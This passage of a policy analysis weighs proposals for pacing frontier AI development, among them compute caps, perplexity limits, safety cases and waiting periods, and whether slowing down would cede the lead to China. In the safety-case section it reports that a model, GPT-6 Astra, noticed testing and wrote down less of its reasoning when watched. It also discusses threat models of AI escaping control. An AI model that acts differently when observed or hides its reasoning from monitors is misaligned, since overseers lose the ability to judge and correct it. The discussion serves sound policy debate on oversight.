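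Researchers can also get more out of each chip. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, writing as Tenobrus, who thinks much of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from more efficient use of compute, and less from larger amounts of it. Cutting research compute by 70% should therefore slow progress by less than 70%, and a cap would give companies another reason to look for efficiencies.

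The disclosure could be useful even without a cap. A company could claim to observe a waiting period while secretly running the forbidden research on unreported chips. That would be much harder if an auditor could account for all the chips.

### Limits based on how well a model predicts text

In September, Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). In November, he proposed a way to measure when companies should stop. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* suggests comparing models by perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text.

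A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Testers give it text that it did not see in training and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. Over N tokens, the average is

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × [ ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N ]

where p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first correct token, and so on. A perfect predictor would score 0. OpenAI reports about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for its latest models. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, these figures mean that the models gave the correct token a typical probability of about 37%, 40% and more than 45%.

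These small improvements came with large changes in what models could do. GPT-3.5 could hold a conversation, while the models below 0.8 have what Pachocki calls transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. He expects further surprises between 0.70 and 0.68, where the typical probability would reach about 50%, but does not know what they will be.

Pachocki therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and on something they must achieve before crossing it. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or software read the reasoning that a model writes down before it answers. Further limits would follow. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that he set neither a first limit nor a date.

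Companies' scores are hard to compare because companies divide text into tokens differently. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its score per token. Suppose two companies' models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total of 1,040 on the logarithmic scale. If the first company splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the second into 1,700, their scores are 0.80 and about 0.61. Only the second company would have crossed a limit of 0.70, although the models are equally good.

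Dividing the total by the number of characters would remove most of this difference. Companies would still have to test their models on the same text and keep it out of their training data. Each would need to trust that the others had done so.

A larger problem is that perplexity covers only pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges in the list of weaknesses quoted in Mint's *Explained* that written reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same on OpenAI's own graph, despite being almost three years apart. A limit slightly below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time, including the first reasoning models. A company near the limit could stop pretraining and put its effort into reinforcement learning.

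Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a perplexity limit might constrain OpenAI more now than it would have in 2024. The limit would also account for gains from better algorithms, which a compute threshold does not. But perplexity cannot be the only measurement, and Pachocki has not chosen the others.

### The dispute over safety cases

Safety gates are the most direct way to tie the speed of AI development to its danger. Before using a new model, a company would have to make a safety case that the model will not cause serious harm or escape human control. If outside auditors were not convinced, the company would have to halt development until it resolved their objections. Amodei sees promise in a similar rule that would block the training or use of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland disagrees and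 prefers a cap on research compute.

Westover, also writing for the AI Futures Project, argues that safety cases slow development too late. He compares relying on them to driving towards a cliff and planning to stop near the edge, which is unwise even when the edge is visible, because the brakes may be weaker than expected. A company could also cause harm without using a dangerous model, since thieves could steal its research methods and build one. And a promise to stop later does little to persuade other companies or countries to stop, whereas slowing down now, at a sacrifice, would show that the company is serious.

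Westover's second objection is that nobody yet knows how to show that a highly capable model is safe. Auditors would have to rely on loose judgement, under heavy pressure to let a valuable product through. He expects dangerous development to continue with auditors' approval. Auditors might also differ in how they treat companies, for reasons unrelated to safety.

The release of GPT-6 Astra gives this objection some support. According to Rodriguez, Astra recognised that it was being tested about half the time, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. However, OpenAI was not required to convince them. A strict safety-case rule would have stopped the release because the result was inconclusive, so Astra also shows what such a rule could add.

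Westover fears both that auditors would approve dangerous models and that a pause might last too long, and these worries partly conflict. Which happens depends on who bears the burden of proof. Weak tests lead to false approval if a company may continue unless the auditors find a danger, but to a very long halt if it must stop until it has shown that the model is safe. A law that mentioned safety cases without assigning the burden of proof would leave the most important decision to the auditors.

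The case for tying delay to evidence is that waiting does not by itself make AI safer. A 90-day waiting period ends whether or not anyone has learned anything, and a compute cap slows harmless research along with dangerous research. A safety gate, which lets a company proceed as soon as it has good evidence of safety, gives the company a reason to solve the problem. The gate can also adapt to dangers that nobody expected when the law was passed, which Anthropic's original thresholds could not do well.

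Westover accepts that risk assessment should influence the pace of development, but disagrees mostly about the order. He would restrict capability research now, with a six-month waiting period, a ban on using models made after January 2026 for AI research, or a compute limit, and develop better risk assessment methods in the meantime. Leicht also favours combining all three types of pacing in sequence. This seems more sensible than choosing one, since a safety case, unlike a cap, needs a mature science of safety.

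### What evaluators inside the companies could add

Amodei wants embedded evaluators to check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims. They could inspect the training process as well as finished models. Embedded evaluators do not slow development by themselves, but they could help check compliance with rules that do. They could check the dates and job logs for a waiting period, and question the staff who classify jobs under a compute cap.

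The evaluators' access would probably be the main weakness, as OpenAI's narrower agreements with its assessors suggest. A law could give every evaluator the same rights, but it could not guarantee that they understand what they see. Leicht warns that even evaluators with good access may struggle if AI systems build new generations in quick succession. This is a reason to add a waiting period, which would give evaluators time to catch up.

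Evaluators may also make coordination possible. In his September plan, Amodei asked companies in democratic countries to agree on common standards and limits, but acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Even with that support, a company that slows down needs to know that its competitors are slowing down too.

### How much delay each measure would buy

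The AI Futures Project has tried to estimate how long these measures would delay AI progress. Its model simulates AI research as a feedback loop. Compute and the work of people and AI models produce more capable models, which speed up the next round of research by doing a larger share of it. The forecasters then restrict one of the inputs and see how much later certain milestones arrive.

The first milestone is an AI that is as good at AI research as the best people and could fully automate it. The second is an AI that could automate nearly all white-collar work.

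| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining, while other research continues | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period, kept throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks to the first milestone, 4 weeks to the second |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period from January 2027 | About 2 months to the first milestone, 3.5 to 5 months to the second |
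| 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 | About a year to an "intelligence explosion", or runaway self-improvement |

The estimates for pretraining delays and waiting periods are medians. Lifland says the results for the longer wait vary widely around the median, and he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay. Larsen and Dean's estimate for the cap is rough, and it is not strictly comparable with the others because it concerns a different event.

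The 14-day wait has a greater effect than the six-week delay because it applies to every new model. A company whose pretraining is on hold can keep working on data, algorithms and reinforcement learning, and then start pretraining with a better plan. A waiting period delays the use of each new model in research, which also delays the models it helps to build.

The delays are still shorter than the sum of the waits. Olle Häggström, who thinks AI development must stop, calls 14 days hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes for illustration that six generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of ability, so six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days. Lifland's estimate of the delay to the second milestone is about a third of that, presumably because research with older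 models continues during each wait.

In September, Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to improve alignment. Lifland estimates that the wait Amodei wants in law would gain two to five months. In the table, the delay to the second milestone is about 1.5 to 2 times as long as the waiting period. If that ratio held for longer waits, which is uncertain, gaining a year would require a wait of at least six months. The agency's power to extend the wait would then matter more than the 60 to 90 days in the law.

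The true delays could be smaller for several reasons. Lifland generously assumes that the rule would cover every small improvement to a model, which closes the easiest loophole. He also assumes that it would start in January 2027, though Congress is very unlikely to pass a law by then. If AI contributes less to research than assumed, withholding the newest model would matter less, but there would also be less acceleration to worry about.

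The forecasters are not neutral. They want to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, and their results make Amodei's steps look small and their colleagues' compute cap look effective. The estimates could still be right, and Lifland still calls the 14-day trial useful practice. Larsen and Dean have low confidence in the details of their own proposal. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they say governments should use it to set up something more lasting.

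### Slower releases, a full pause or no limit

Some rules would slow releases without slowing development. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes a scenario in which companies keep building models but hold them back longer for safety tests, and suggests that American regulation is heading that way. Amodei's June proposal was mostly of this type. Delayed releases give banks, hospitals and software companies more time to repair their systems before criminals get a new hacking tool.

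ChinaTalk does not count delaying releases as pacing, because capabilities keep growing inside the company. A company barred from selling its newest model can still use it to build the next one, and may have more computing power for research because fewer customers are using the model. Delaying releases would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which began during a test. Westover adds that the public would know less about what the most capable models can do.

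Häggström thinks the risks call for a halt, and compares Amodei's proposal to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland also favours a halt, but his plan is conditional. He would pause AI development to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume development as slowly as they could without falling behind.

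Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would restrict large training runs and dangerous research but let people keep using today's safe applications. Because the two governments do not trust each other, verification is central to the plan. Rodriguez similarly argues that halting the development of more powerful models would not take ChatGPT away from anyone, and that people have barely begun to use the abilities of existing models.

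Amodei rejects a pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits of AI are large. Leicht objects that a country could halt progress and later resume it in a worse position. The disagreement with Lifland is largely about how long safety research needs. If a year or two is enough, a moderate domestic slowdown could work. Lifland thinks that reducing risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require international coordination.

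Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, opposes the whole approach. In comments reported by Freedom Bunker, he calls the regulator a single point of failure and says that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never discusses aligning the officials who could shut it down. He also expects leading companies, which can afford many lawyers, to write the rules and keep competitors out.

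His first objection applies more to proposals that have an official judge safety cases, which involves a great deal of discretion, than to a fixed waiting period or compute cap, which leaves much less room for favouritism. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for blocking models, to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid disputed judgements, but would still rather the government made them than the companies.

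The second objection has some force against a compute cap. A new competitor with few customers may need nearly all its computing power for research, so a 15% cap would restrict it much more than a company that uses most of its chips to serve paying users. Legislators could exempt developers below a certain size, but an exempt company could then advance quickly until it reached that size. Alternatively, they could give every large developer the same absolute allowance, which would favour the smaller ones.

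### The tests applied

| Test | Waiting period in law | Compute cap | Perplexity limits | Safety cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next step | Fairly strong: a fixed number of days, but no agreed definition of a new model | Mixed: a clear limit, no condition for lifting it | Weak: no first limit or milestone chosen | Mixed: evidence is the condition, with no standard for it |
| Default | Weak: the company may use the model once time runs out, unless an agency extends the wait | Strong: the cap stays until someone changes it | Strong on paper: development stops at the limit | Depends on who bears the burden of proof |
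| Use of time | Mixed: time to study the model, while other research continues | Mixed: more compute for safety, most of it for customers | Strong in principle: the milestone names the work | Strong in principle: safety work ends the delay |
| Present effect | Small: Anthropic's 14-day trial | None yet | Small: OpenAI has published its scores | Small: OpenAI has begun to prepare safety cases |
| Outside check | Mixed: possible with job logs | Potentially strong: auditors count chips | Weak until companies share a test | Mixed: outside auditors without settled methods |
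| Record | Too early | Too early | Too early | Poor for similar company promises, which several companies weakened |

None of these proposals is a deferral in itself, because each would slow something once it was in force. They could become deferrals if companies and legislators spent a long time discussing the perfect measurement. Perplexity limits are the most vulnerable to this, since developers could endorse the idea for years without choosing a number. Westover similarly says of safety cases that governments should not wait for a mature science of risk assessment.

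A combination would score better than any of the four alone. Congress could cap research compute from a fixed date and let an agency raise a company's cap once the company had made a convincing safety case. Capability research would stay slow if nobody acted, and a company that wanted to go faster would have to produce evidence. The agency would still need a standard for that evidence, and companies would press for a lenient one, but a delay in setting the standard would no longer benefit them.

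Any frontier developer could do the first part of this without a law, by having an auditor verify its use of compute and publishing the share that goes to each purpose. OpenAI similarly published its perplexity scores, although they help competitors see where it stands. Larsen and Dean expect later regulation to be quicker to write and easier to apply if companies have already tested the method. The published shares would also show how much compute companies now use for capability research, which Larsen and Dean could only guess in their hypothetical example.

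## Would an American slowdown give China the lead?

A congressional cap on research compute would not bind developers in China. That is the main objection to pacing, and politicians also use it against much lighter AI rules.

If American developers are a few months ahead and Chinese developers will not slow down, a rule that delays the Americans by half a year could use up most of their lead. If AI is building its own successors by then, a lead of months could grow into a large difference in ability, and the country in second place might never catch up. In Situational Awareness' *the free world must prevail*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compares the resulting military advantage to having nuclear weapons. He adds that every month of lead also matters for safety, because countries in a tight race would abandon caution. By this argument, part of a lead's value is the time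 it gives developers to work on safety, which is how supporters of pacing want to use it.

President Trump told Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, in September that the United States must beat China, according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Anthropic describes a good scenario for 2028 in which the United States has tightened export controls and kept its compute advantage, and a bad one in which Chinese companies have caught up. Anthropic would profit from restrictions on its Chinese rivals, but it could still be right about the danger.

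### What nine times the compute would buy

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, assumes that pacing is justified on safety grounds and asks whether the United States could do it without falling behind China. Parrack thinks it could, because the few months by which American models lead matter less than compute, and the United States has about nine times as much compute as China.

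More compute speeds up research, but with diminishing returns. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. On these figures, research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute, so a lab with twice its rival's research compute would be about 1.4 times as fast.

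The hypothetical company in Larsen and Dean's proposal cut capability research from 64% of its compute to 19%. If an American lab with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart made the same cut while the Chinese lab stayed at 64%, the two would have almost equal research compute. If the Chinese lab raised its share to 80%, the American lab would be about 9% slower. Even with equal research compute, Chinese labs would probably gain ground, because they have kept within months of the frontier with far less, partly by learning from American models.

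Parrack also argues that a steadier pace might lose little time, since OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to forced pauses and a cancelled release. Pacing would also give American labs time to protect their secrets, and a lead is worth little if spies can steal it overnight. He adds that compute matters for using AI as well as for research. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, America would have about 17 times as much compute left for other uses as China. If three American labs each matched it, the figure would fall to 15.

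He considers three ways the argument could fail. One is that China pools its compute in a national project while American companies cannot pool theirs. If America has nine times as much AI compute as China, an American lab with more than a ninth of the American total would still have more than all of China, but a smaller lab would not. China would also have to take chips away from customers to pool everything.

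Export controls could also fail. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicts that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC will remain behind in 2027 and 2028, because only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, but that China will keep relying on some smuggling. If all American developers spent 19% of their compute on research and all Chinese developers spent 64%, the United States would have about 2.7 times China's research compute. If China then tripled its chips while America's total stayed the same, China would be slightly ahead. A cap therefore needs regular review against China's chip supply.

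The third possibility is that the United States loses its lead by accident. If American developers were seven months ahead and worked at half speed while Chinese developers kept their present pace, the lead would last 14 months. At 80% of full speed, it would last almost three years. A full halt would use up the lead in seven months, so a moderate slowdown leaves more time to notice a mistake.

### How large is the gap?

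Published estimates of the American lead range from two months to more than a year, largely because they measure different things. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares the two countries' total compute, including chips that serve customers. *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), from the security company Recorded Future, estimates how far Chinese models are behind. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* also estimates this gap, and finds it much smaller than earlier estimates did. ChinaTalk draws on two other estimates, one by the research group Epoch AI based on release dates and one by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, based on the compute available to leading labs.

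| Estimate | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, May 2025 | National AI compute | US 77%, China 12% |
| Parrack, October 2026 | National AI compute | About 9 to 1 |
| IFP | Compute of leading labs, including what Chinese labs rent abroad | About 16 to 1, worth a lead of 13 months |
| Epoch AI | Public release dates | About 7 months |
| Recorded Future, May 2025 | Models | 3 to 6 months |
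| Asia Society | Models | 2 to 3 months, down from 12 to 14 |

Release dates probably understate the American lead. Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before release, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk would add about two months to the lead to account for this. One strong release can abruptly change opinions about the size of the lead. According to ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, the Chinese model Kimi K3 alarmed Americans who had thought the US was pulling further ahead.

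scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to compare the length of task that models can complete, because it is easier to relate to economic value. If that length doubles every four months, a seven-month lead means completing tasks more than three times as long.

How much any gap matters depends on whether the race has an end. Asia Society argues that it does not, since rivals can copy each advance, and notes that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. That weakens the claim that second place is permanent, though four years as the only holder of a decisive weapon would still be a long time.

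### Holding back releases and limiting research

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind American labs and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them. It calls this kind of following "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. The best-known method is distillation, but Chinese labs can also adopt proven techniques, steal secrets or wait until training data become cheaper.

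Delaying releases reduces how much Chinese labs gain from distillation. If distillation speeds them up by six months and American companies hold each model back for an extra six months, Chinese labs lose about six months of newer models to learn from. American companies still have the better models internally, so the true gap stays about the same or widens. Measured by release dates, the gap could appear to shrink at first because American models would come out later, and critics might conclude that the US was losing its lead even though the policy was working.

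Limits on research slow American progress, so they use up part of the lead. ChinaTalk expects the loss to be bearable because each step up in ability takes several times more compute, so giving up a large share of compute slows progress less than it seems. If 16 times the compute is worth 13 months, as IFP estimates, each doubling is worth a little over three, and cutting research compute by 70% would set American labs back roughly five to six months. That is most of a seven-month lead, though Chinese labs would also have less to copy.

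American companies are trying to stop distillation without slowing down. They now hide their models' full reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. Hiding reasoning does less to protect programming skills, because customers still see the code and many of the actions a model takes. One distillation campaign by Alibaba targeted software engineering and involved 151 million exchanges.

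### A lead of months against a need for years

Lifland thinks making AI safe would require slowing down for many years, longer than even a 14-month lead would allow, so he calls for an international agreement. He doubts that researchers are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI speeds up their work.

Smaller measures are less likely to give China the lead. The AI Futures Project expects Amodei's waiting period to delay automated AI research by two months, which is less than most estimates of the American lead. It expects a 15% compute cap to cause a delay of a year, which is longer than the present lead but shorter than the 13 to 14 months by which China would trail without American models to follow. Whether the United States would stay ahead under that cap therefore depends on how much Chinese labs rely on following American models.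 Comparing today's models can't settle this, because Chinese labs would keep what they have already learned from American ones.

### China's reaction and the talks so far

China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded to Amodei's September essay two days later, telling reporters that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The state-backed newspaper Global Times accused Amodei of trying to curb Chinese AI. On 2 December Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount", according to Faisal's *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post.

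Guo did not explicitly reject limits that would apply to both countries, and China's cyberspace regulator has warned about AI escaping human control. But the American calls to slow down came with demands for tighter curbs on Chinese developers, so Beijing may see them as a plan to preserve the American lead. Chip controls make a unilateral slowdown safer for America but may also make an agreement harder to reach.

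The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). They then agreed to meet again in November and to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The official texts in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) differ mainly in that Washington calls AI "super intelligence". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

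Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country first needs a domestic system requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on when to alert each other. California's SB 53 provides part of such a reporting system, but a federal freeze on state laws could remove it.

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, Bessent said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, also reports an agreement on guardrails but not what they require. Three days before the meeting, Washington had tightened limits on advanced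 chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but it is unclear whether it took place.

None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI, and if the talks lapse, both can carry on as before. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an AI arms-control treaty "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future. IFP recommends that the two countries use the dialogue for something more modest, writing joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and preparing ways to verify compliance. They could do this before either wanted a slowdown, which neither could safely agree to without verification.

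### When the objection justifies a delay

Losing the lead to China is a weak objection to rules that do not slow research. A Chinese lab gains nothing when an employer in Denver has to test hiring software for bias, and incident reports take little time from model development. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* makes a similar argument about disclosure and testing rules. Better security for model weights would protect the American lead.

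If a research limit is expected to delay American labs by about as much as their lead over China, the risk of losing that lead is a good reason to make the limit conditional. Congress could, for example, let a cap rise if an agency found that American labs no longer had twice the research compute of their Chinese counterparts, a ratio Parrack mentions. The agency could also compare Chinese models with the best unreleased American ones. OpenAI's framework allows the company to make that judgement about its own rivals, but a company should not do so because it would gain by concluding that they were close behind.

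People who raise the objection should be able to say what would satisfy it. Lifland's plan includes such a condition: he would resume development if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race. But some arguments about China are used to justify delaying rules whatever the facts are. According to these arguments, America must not waste a large lead, and slowing down is too risky if the lead is small. American restraint is also pointless if China refuses to slow down, and China will cheat if it agrees. Someone who believes all four claims would accept no rule, whatever the measurements showed.

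Trump comes close to this position. In Shenzhen he claimed the United States leads the world in AI, then rejected any global regulation that could "control or restrain" it, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. He has also called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. If he means that, he sees no danger worth slowing down for, so a larger American lead would not change his mind about pacing.
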